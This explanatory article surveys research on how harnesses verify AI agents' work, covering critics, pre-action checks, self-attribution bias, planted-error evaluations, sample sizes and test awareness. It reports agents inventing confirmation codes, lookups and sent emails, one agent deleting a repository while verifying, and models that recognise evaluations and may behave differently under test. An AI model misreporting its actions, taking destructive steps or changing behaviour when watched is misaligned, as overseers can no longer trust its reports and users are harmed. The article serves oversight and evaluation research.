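A developer who can't rely on an agent's report can change how the harness checks the work. The harness can require a check before an action runs, after each edit or when the agent declares the task finished. It can also send the work to a separate reviewer. It controls what the checker sees, which may be the task alone, the changes, the agent's claims about them or the whole trajectory. In the kettle run, these choices determine which errors a check could expose.

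| Check | Evidence it needs | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refund call | The customer's message and earlier tool results | Order number 48213 appears in neither |
| Straight after the call | The payment service's error message | The refund failed |
| When the agent declares the task finished | The refunds table | No refund exists |
| Independent review of the final report | The tool log | The agent invented the confirmation code and the status lookup |

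Only the check before the call could stop a refund from going to the wrong person.

### Seventeen ways to arrange the checks

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 arrangements using seven coding models. Each model attempted about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, three times each. The table gives the range of average changes in accuracy within each group of arrangements, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without added checking.

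| Arrangement | Designs | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gates at completion | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for gates that reject the work | 1.48–1.56 for gates that reject the work |
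| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The gates reopened the task when the agent tried to finish. Some prompted it to inspect its changes or run checks, while others rejected the work and prompted it to continue. In the independent reviews, a separate model called the critic started in a fresh context with the task description and access to the agent's live environment. It could run its own checks but not change the work. The agent then received the critic's findings and revised the work.

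Review was cheap partly because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output costs less than a quarter of what Qwen3.7-Max's does, and Qwen3.7-Max was one of the agents. With a gate, the agent itself does the extra work. After a rejection sent as a user message, agents took a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model.

With so few tasks, chance could easily change a single model's result. A rough calculation gives a standard error of up to 8 points for one model and about 3 for the average of seven. The review gains on Terminal-Bench are at least about twice that, but most of the other gains are not. Nearly all the designs also share the same baseline runs, so a baseline that scored low by chance would make all of them look better.

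Review's advantage is much less certain on SWE-bench Verified, where the best review design gained 6.6 points and the best gate 6.2. One agent, Kimi-K2.7-Code, gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from review. Excluding that agent, the best review design gained an average of 4.8 points and the best gate 6.7. Review still cost about a third less than the gates that rejected the work.

The evidence on what the critic should see is mixed. When the critic worked from the task requirements, adding the agent's trajectory raised the average gain on Terminal-Bench from 6.9 to 9.5 points but lowered it on SWE-bench Verified from 6.6 to 3.9. Also directing the critic to the agent's claims made no consistent difference. In blind human comparisons of results on 18 visual and interactive tasks, reviews based on the changes beat those based on the trajectory. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend giving the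 critic the task and the changes by default, because adding the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%.

More review raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench somewhat, from 62.7% with one critic to 65.8% with four critics working independently and 66.1% with four successive rounds. The four critics cost 19% less in total than the four rounds, because the agent revised its work once instead of after every round. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

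### How checks helped and harmed

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to find dates in log files, tested it and declared the task complete. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own comparisons succeeded. The critic found a calculation in which the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out. In both cases the critic gave the agent a failure it could reproduce.

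Checks also ruined good work. In a task that required a repository and a deployment process, Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work and deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the script that deployed the site, and the agent failed to restore everything. It had passed the same task without the instruction. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the task after a gate prompted it to recheck, because it published test content and didn't remove it. A critic that can't modify the work is less likely to cause such damage.

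The results for the two coding benchmarks are changes in final accuracy, so they don't show how many errors each arrangement detected. A critic that found an error too late for the agent to fix it would get no credit. This happened in one run, where GLM-5.2 reached its 45-minute limit after the critic correctly identified a fault. The graders, like other checks of the final state, also couldn't show whether a design caught any invented actions.

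### Checking edits and checking finished work

Without added checks, agents on Terminal-Bench ran a recognised checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns, before the next edit or the end of the run. Luo and colleagues report a rate of 99.5% on the same benchmark, but they measured the share of finished candidates that agents checked, not the share of editing turns. An agent that edits a program ten times and then tests it once has checked 10% of its editing turns and 100% of its finished candidates. Luo and colleagues' judges also counted even listing a directory as a check.

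Reminders made agents check more often, but accuracy did not always improve. When a reminder arrived as a user message after an edit, agents ran a recognised check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. Average accuracy rose by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench but fell by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but missed word substitutions that the task did not allow. Another compared the output of two database queries but never checked whether the new one was fast enough. Kraishan's instruction to check every tool result had little effect, while telling Codex what its runtime checks were for helped greatly. The content of an instruction therefore probably matters more than its presence.

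### Checks before an action runs

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, designed a check for actions that change something, such as sending a payment. Their method, BlackSwan, holds back the action while the agent goes through three stages:

1. **Expect:** The model predicts what the action will accomplish.
2. **Suspect:** Before gathering any new evidence, it lists specific ways the action could be wrong and ties each one to a part of the code, such as a parameter.
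3. **Test:** It looks for evidence on each suspicion, using read-only calls where necessary. If the evidence confirms even one, the agent has to draft a different action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had sent a message to cancel. An agent that asks how the list could be wrong has a reason to look for the cancellation. In the kettle run, such an agent might suspect that order 48213 did not belong to the customer and look it up before requesting the refund.

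On 417 difficult tasks from AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without checks and 84.7% with BlackSwan. With ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence that an action is right, it completed 63.5%. ACCORD's developers had reported 69.8%, but Oh and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description, so their version may be somewhat weaker.

They also varied two parts of the procedure separately, with the model's extended reasoning turned off.

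| What the agent looks for | Written down before testing | Not written down |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the action is wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence that the action is right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action helped only when the agent had to write down its suspicions first. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model otherwise tends to raise only concerns it expects to resolve easily. With a written list, it has to reach a verdict on each concern.

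BlackSwan rejected the action that ended the task in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. BlackSwan's percentages suggest that its rejections were related to real problems. However, none of these figures are detection or false alarm rates, because a task that the agent repaired after a rejection counts as successful.

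Checks before an action are poorly suited to finding omissions, since an agent that forgets a required change never proposes an action to check. Omissions were the most common error with every method. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BlackSwan also doesn't check ordinary messages, so it could miss an invented confirmation code that the agent gave directly to a customer. With three of the four models, agents using BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as agents without checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much.

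### Critics that reject too much

In *CAST* (2026), Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to judge each of an agent's actions, including messages to the user, before it ran. To create the training data, a group of language models labelled actions from 2,500 customer-service runs as valid or faulty. An action was faulty if it relied on invented information, broke a rule or used the wrong tool. The labelling models had access to reference solutions where available, but the critics had only the information the agent had at that step.

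Saeidi and colleagues then paired different critics with the same agent, Qwen3-32B. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their published shares of correct and faulty actions.

| Critic | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% | n/a |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 31.8% | 15.9% | 18% |
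| Qwen3-8B, trained | 30.4% | 19.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the valid actions, which caused the agent to make unnecessary revisions. Two large Qwen models used as prompted critics also lowered success. The trained critics barely changed success on a single attempt but made success more consistent over four attempts. They were also much better than GPT-4.1 at detecting actions based on invented information.

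A checker can reject actions often and still improve accuracy, as BlackSwan did while rejecting 54.4% of the actions it checked. One likely reason is that BlackSwan had to find evidence of a suspected error before rejecting an action, whereas GPT-4.1 could reject one after only reading it. The two studies used different tasks and agents, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Checks that share evidence with the work

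A check is weak if it reuses the source of the error. If an agent takes a sales figure from an outdated draft, adding up the draft's numbers again will confirm the wrong figure. Several attempts by one model can likewise share an error.

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each task in APEX-Agents ten times. The tasks come from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. A majority vote would therefore have missed many correct answers and could not have corrected any error that all ten attempts shared.

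VeriHarness has the same model check the ten attempts. The model can use the source files, tools for inspecting them and written instructions for finding common mistakes. One instance investigates the values the attempts disagree on. Another tries to disprove the values they agree on and looks for missing requirements. A third reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and plans revisions.

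In the worked example, the task is to find a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give US$100 million from a draft, and a third gives US$120 million from the final report. Checking the version history settles which amount is correct. Because all three attempts agree on the currency, only the instance that questions points of agreement has a reason to check it. That instance finds that the figure should be in euros.

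Across five benchmarks of office work, data analysis and coding, VeriHarness raised the average score over a single attempt by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing the best attempt without revising it gave gains of 4.4 and 4.1 points. A verifier with the same files and tools, but without the procedure or the written instructions, achieved only about half of these gains, so the model needed direction on what to check as well as access to evidence.

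Comparing the method with a single attempt understates its cost, because each task required ten attempts before checking began. Producing about 26,000 attempts cost more than $100,000, or roughly $4 each. Majority voting and simpler forms of judging used the same ten attempts and gained less, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the method's larger gain.

A tool also has to test the program under review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and ran commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of these, it ran only its own corrected version of the program, so counting every execution as evidence about the original would have been wrong in nearly all of them. Across all 300 reviews, the agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%).

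### What a shortened record hides

A checker that can't inspect the environment depends heavily on the record it receives. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tests how shortening that record affects the checker's judgments. Seven models judged about 2,200 agent runs and pairs of runs from four benchmarks, using four verification methods. The researchers then shortened the records in three ways and counted how many correct judgments were lost.

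| What the shortened record leaves out | Correct judgments lost |
|---|---|
| The individual operations inside a larger action | 31.0% |
| The work of another agent, apart from its result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history | 20.3% |

A judgment was lost when a model gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict. Models that judged the record directly gave wrong verdicts more often, while those that had to examine their evidence declined to decide more often. Declining is safer for an evaluator because it shows that more evidence is needed. Restoring the missing details recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments but spoiled 5.2% of those that had not been lost.

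These losses aren't the same as a fall in overall accuracy, because the study started only with correct judgments, and some wrong ones may have become right when the record changed. On the other hand, the shortened histories replaced earlier steps with a neutral marker, while a real summary can contain a false statement and could mislead a checker more seriously.

The full trajectory did not consistently help the coding critics, partly because they could test the finished work themselves. But a checker has to see an agent's tool calls to know whether the agent really looked up a refund. Wang and colleagues concluded from their 95 failed runs that independent judges who read the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures. They based this on a language model's assessment of what would have worked and did not run the judges.

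### Leniency towards one's own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. In one experiment, models wrote patches for SWE-bench and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a follow-up turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

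The patches were the same in each format, so differences in quality can't explain the fall. The models gave higher ratings mainly to faulty patches. In one test involving security flaws, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Stating that the model had written a patch made little difference. The effect came mostly from where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch.

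When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches from another model, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. A test that uses errors planted by the evaluator could therefore miss a model's bias toward its own work. The experiments used short conversations, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the labels that tell a model whether text came from itself, a user, a tool or a stored memory. They placed a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's earlier reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they repeated the statement under an outside label. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the statement. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, the best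 label raised the rate from 16.7% to 70.0%.

The original version did not repeat the statement, so part of this increase came from drawing attention to it. In a further experiment on Qwen2.5-72B, marking the repeated statement and giving it an outside label both contributed. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the labels increased reported errors more than they improved answers. Each combination had only 30 problems, all in mathematics or logic.

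These findings agree with *ReflecTool-Bench*, where models diagnosed other assistants' mistakes better than their own, and with *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), where models often missed errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. A fresh conversation may not remove the problem completely. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in new conversations, without knowing which model had written them. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing its errors were.

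### Separating context, model and computation

A reviewer may do better because it starts in a fresh context, is a different model or adds computation. The critic in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* usually had all three advantages, so we can't tell from its gains which one mattered. BlackSwan used the agent's own model and context, so neither a fresh context nor a different model is necessary for a useful check.

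*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared ways of having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. It was 28.6% for a review in a fresh session, 27.1% for one review in the original session, and 21.7% for two reviews there. The fresh session's advantage was statistically significant only over the two reviews. An extra review was therefore more useful in a fresh session, but these results don't show that a fresh session beats a single review in the original one.

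In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same material to other models. Together, one fresh review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. Both used two reviews, so the number of reviews can't explain the gap. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain could have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models.

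In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Each percentage is the share of 116 programming tasks that passed.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
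| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 gained 18.1 points when Claude reviewed its programs and 12.9 points when it reviewed them itself, so much of the gain from Claude's review may have come from having a second pass. Review by a different model made results worse when the reviewer was the weaker programmer. Reviewers could rewrite the program, so a review was partly a second attempt at the task. Claude solved slightly more tasks on its own than by correcting GPT-5.5's programs, at about half the cost.

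Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't ensure that it can tell correct work from incorrect work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge 2,180 coding submissions, half of them wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong submissions, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model's error detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by more than 15 points. The coding critics may have been more useful because they returned specific findings that the agent could test, not just a verdict.

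The following comparisons can separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | One model reviewing its own work in the original conversation and in a new one | The work, the instructions and the number of reviews |
| Different model | Several models reviewing the same wrong work in new conversations, including the model that wrote it | The evidence and the computing budget, with allowance for each reviewer's general ability |
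| Extra computation | A review and an equal amount of extra work by the original agent | The total computing budget |

Khullar and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of context, because the same model rates the same patch in different positions. *Verification Mirage* isolates the effect of authorship better than most studies, because every model judges every model's errors. This matters because weaker models' errors are easier to detect, as Zhou and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family.

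Matching the computing budget is less common. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gave a single agent a longer prompt so that it used about as many tokens as a system that split a tax task among several agents. The single agent used about 10% more tokens than it had with the original prompt, gained at most one percentage point and remained 6.5 points behind. With only 40 cases, the researchers could not rule out that the split system's advantage came from its larger budget, so they reported the result as inconclusive under a rule they had set in advance.

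## A worked evaluation with controls and sample sizes

The tax study was inconclusive partly because 40 cases were too few. An evaluator can choose the controls and work out how many cases a test needs before paying for any runs. Suppose a company that runs training courses has an office agent that changes bookings and emails customers. The company wants to know whether the agent should check its work before reporting back. The company, its agent and their results are fictional.

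### The design

The evaluators write 400 tasks, such as moving Ms Okafor's booking from 3 March to 10 March and emailing her the new room number. Each task starts from a fresh copy of the company's records and has one correct set of changes. Many tasks should be moderately difficult. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested programs that steer an agent while it works. One program changed the pass rate on only three of 21 tasks, because agents almost always passed the easy tasks and almost never passed the hard ones. Easy tasks are still useful because they provide the correct work needed to measure false alarms.

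The agent attempts each task once. It gets 320 right, leaves a wrong record in 72, and invents an action in eight, for example by claiming to have sent an email it never sent. A run with both faults counts as an invention. Eight inventions are too few to study, so the evaluators plant 100 more. They copy 100 of the correct runs and remove one tool call and its result from each copy, but keep the agent's sentence about the call. In 50 copies the missing call is a lookup, such as confirming that a room is free. In the other 50 it is an email, which the evaluators also delete from the outbox.

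This makes a true claim false without changing the agent's wording. The evaluators have to choose lookups whose results no later step used, and remove any private reasoning that mentions the call. The error is still artificial because the agent had good evidence when it wrote the claim, whereas a real hallucination may follow a failed call or missing information.

Two programs look for the natural errors. One compares the bookings and outbox with those a correct run would leave. The other compares each claim in the agent's report with the tool log, and a person reads the claims it can't match.

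The harness saves the history and environment when the agent has drafted its final report but nobody has seen it. Emails wait in the outbox until then. The evaluators continue from each saved moment in three ways:

- **No check:** The harness accepts the work as it is.
- **Check:** The harness asks the agent to check its work and its report, list any errors and repair them. The agent can use all its tools.
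- **Equal extra computation:** The harness tells the agent that it may continue working, without mentioning errors or checks. The agent gets as many tokens as the check used from the same moment.

An LLM judge reads what the agent wrote during the check and decides whether the agent reported an error, without knowing whether the run contains one. The evaluators then calculate the error detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of runs that end with correct records and a true report. They set the rule in advance that the company will adopt the check only if it gets more runs right than the same amount of extra computation does and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

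### The results and the verdict

| Work the agent checked | Runs | Agent reported an error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: email never sent | 50 | 38 (76%) | 63% to 86% |
| Planted: lookup never made | 50 | 22 (44%) | 31% to 58% |
| All planted inventions | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50% to 69% |
| The same 100 runs, untouched | 100 | 12 (12%) | 7% to 20% |
| Natural inventions | 8 | 3 (38%) | 14% to 69% |
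| Natural wrong records | 72 | 27 (38%) | 27% to 49% |
| All correct natural runs | 320 | 38 (12%) | 9% to 16% |

The headline figure of 60% depends on the mix of errors. If 90 of the 100 planted errors had been missing emails, the same agent would have scored about 73%. An agent that opens the outbox can see that an email is missing, but the company's records don't show whether a lookup took place. To catch an invented lookup, the agent has to search its own trajectory. It might help if the harness gave the agent a list of its tool calls, and the company could test this next.

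The catch rate is lower for natural inventions than for planted ones, but with only eight natural cases, the confidence interval runs from 14% to 69%. The planted errors may have been easier to catch, or the difference may be due to chance.

The next table shows how the 400 natural runs ended.

| Arm | Records right and report true | Wrong record | Invented action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 320 (80.0%) | 72 | 8 |
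| Check | 334 (83.5%) | 60 | 6 |
| Equal extra computation | 329 (82.3%) | 62 | 9 |

The check repaired 18 runs and spoiled four, a net gain of 3.5 percentage points over no check (95% interval about 1.2 to 5.8). Compared with equal extra computation, it did better on 14 tasks and worse on nine, an advantage of only 1.25 points (interval about −1.1 to 3.6). The check fails the company's rule. It may still be slightly better than extra computation, but this test can't show that it is.

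### The false conclusions that controls prevent

The agent flagged 60 of the planted inventions, and without the untouched copies the company would count all 60 as detections. But the agent also reported errors in 12% of the untouched copies. The same adjustment used for Kraishan's 26.8% baseline gives a detection rate of (0.60 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 55%.

Without the no-check arm, the company might credit the check with the whole 83.5%, although 80% of the work was already right before the check began. This arm requires no extra runs, since the evaluators only grade the saved work. However, an agent told to expect a check may work less carefully from the start, and the evaluators could detect that only with separate full runs.

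The company needs the arm with equal extra computation to distinguish the benefit of checking from the benefit of more work. The 25.4-point gain that Luo and colleagues found after the first candidate doesn't separate the two, because it compares two moments in the same runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not give their no-check baseline the extra computation.

A control that retries without feedback can reverse a result. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight more attempts when their first program failed. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks without retries and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But it solved 74.9% when it received only the original task again. Models that saw their failed program often reproduced it almost exactly. The disadvantage of seeing it shrank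 as the models improved, and at seven billion parameters there was no clear difference between the two kinds of retry.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the effects of different parts of the feedback. It used even smaller models and 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models solved 26 cases when they saw the failed program with facts from running it, and 26 when they started afresh. They solved 18 fewer with the failed program alone, and 15 fewer when generic bullet points replaced the facts. The facts therefore seem to have helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed program. These results may not apply to larger models. Both experiments also used tests to tell when an attempt had succeeded. An office agent doesn't have such tests, so the company's control lets the agent continue instead of starting again.

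An evaluation can also use a placebo as a control. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, a placebo controller left costs about the same (0.98 times normal), while three real controllers that requested verification more often raised them by 19% to 47% without improving success.

The comparison with random flagging matters if the company holds back suspicious work instead of letting the agent repair it. The agent reported errors in 68 of the 400 natural runs (17%), and 30 of those 68 were wrong. Holding back all 68 would cut the share of tasks that reach customers with an error from 20% to 12.5%, while holding back 17% of runs at random would cut it to 16.6%. The agent's judgement therefore accounts for 4.1 points of the 7.5-point reduction, and the rest comes from delivering less work. One rule in Gurram's runtime monitor did worse than chance, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of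 dates as unsupported figures.

The evaluators also repeat the check on the same saved work so that they don't mistake run-to-run variation for a difference between arms. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of labels even at temperature 0, a setting meant to reduce randomness. Lowering the temperature isn't a good remedy anyway, because *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it can change the average score and can make scores vary more between questions while reducing variation within each question.

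Finally, two people label a random sample of the judge's decisions without seeing its labels or knowing which runs contain errors. Suppose they find that the judge recognises 95% of real error reports but also sees one in 10% of checks that reported nothing. If the true rate of reports is *r*, the judge will record

0.95r + 0.10(1 − r)

For the planted errors, the recorded 60% then implies a true rate of 59%. For the untouched copies, the recorded 12% implies a true rate of only about 2%, so nearly all the apparent false alarms would be the judge's mistakes. The company could have rejected a good check because of them.

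Piloting the labels is also worthwhile. Kraishan first tried three labels, which separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, but the judge's agreement with a human reached a kappa of only 0.47. Merging the three labels into two raised kappa to 0.69. Kraishan used the same trials for both schemes, so a fresh sample would have been a better test of the simpler one.

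### How many errors are enough

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of true errors, not the number of runs. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends methods such as the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(np + z²/2 ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

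For 60 errors caught out of 100, the Wilson interval is 50% to 69%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and high rates. If an agent caught 20 errors out of 20, the formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, implying certainty that the agent never misses an error. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations.

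Comparing two checks takes many more errors than measuring one. Suppose one check catches 60% of errors and another 70%. The evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. The number of errors for each check is

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

where 0.65 is the average of the two rates. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation. For a difference of 5 points instead of 10, each check would need about 1,470 errors.

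The evaluators need far fewer errors if they try both checks on the same ones. Miller shows that such pairing reduces noise when the same items tend to be hard for both systems. If the results of the two checks have a correlation of 0.5, about 177 errors, each checked both ways, would be enough, compared with 712 for two separate groups. Small differences still require many tasks. The company would need roughly 2,900 to confirm the 1.25-point advantage over equal extra computation.

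Repeating runs on the same task adds less information than it seems to, because the results tend to agree. With *m* runs per task and a within-task correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Suppose the evaluators run the check three times on each of the 100 planted errors, and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is then 2, so the 300 results give as much information as 150 independent ones. If the agent catches the error in 180 of the 300 runs, the correct interval is about 52% to 67%, while treating all 300 as independent would give 54% to 65%.

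A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly ran each question 64 times and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require searching several documents. Those figures are for correct answers, and the correlation for detected errors could be different. Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, for a fixed total number of runs, more tasks are better than more runs per task. At a correlation of 0.5, one hundred tasks with four runs each give a standard error about 65% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. But the first interval formula in their paper treats all runs as independent, which would make the results look too precise.

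Different tasks can also be related. If the evaluators produced their 400 tasks from 20 templates, an agent that misread one template might fail all 20 versions of it. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

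These sample sizes are the main reason to plant errors. If an agent invents an action in 2% of runs, collecting 100 natural inventions takes about 5,000 runs, and collecting the 177 needed for a paired comparison takes about 8,850. Reading 5,000 runs to find the inventions would take at least 2,500 hours at the 30 to 40 minutes per run that the *TRAIL* annotators needed, although a program that compares reports with tool logs could do much of this work. Natural inventions may also come mostly from a few tasks with missing information, in which case 100 of them would provide less information than 100 independent errors.

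Evaluators can plant errors in 100 correct runs to get 100 errors, but planted errors are somewhat less realistic than natural ones. A sensible compromise is to compare checks on planted errors, collect natural errors as the agent works, and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

### Agents that recognise a test

More runs won't correct the bias if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each proprietary family the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could also be told apart from real ones by the internal activity of all six models it studied.

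*EvalDetectBench* measures whether a model recognises a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted and acts on it. But the paper cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness also changed its safety-related behaviour, so evaluators can't assume that recognition is harmless. The office agent might check more carefully because it suspects it is being graded, or less carefully because it believes no real customer will be affected.

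Comparing arms removes some of this problem because every arm starts from the same tasks, but a request to look for errors could itself reveal the test. The company can reduce that risk by using the same request in ordinary work. It can also mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the model can't, though it could be hiding what it recognises.

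The real transcripts should come from the same model family as the agent. In a six-model comparison by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, every model tested rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. If the company compared its agent's test runs with another model's ordinary work, a difference in style could be mistaken for test recognition.

### Questions for a claim that an agent verifies its own work

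1. Does the claim cover wrong work, false statements about the work, or both?
2. What evidence, apart from the agent's own account, shows which runs were wrong?
3. Did the agent make the errors itself, or did someone plant them?
4. How many true errors could it have caught, and how many separate tasks did they come from?
5. How often did it report errors in correct work?
6. Did the agent without the check get the same amount of computation?
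7. If the check held work back, how much better did it do than random selection at the same rate?
8. Did people label a sample of the judge's decisions without knowing which runs contained errors?
9. Would the agent get the same instruction to check in ordinary use, and could it tell that it was in a test?
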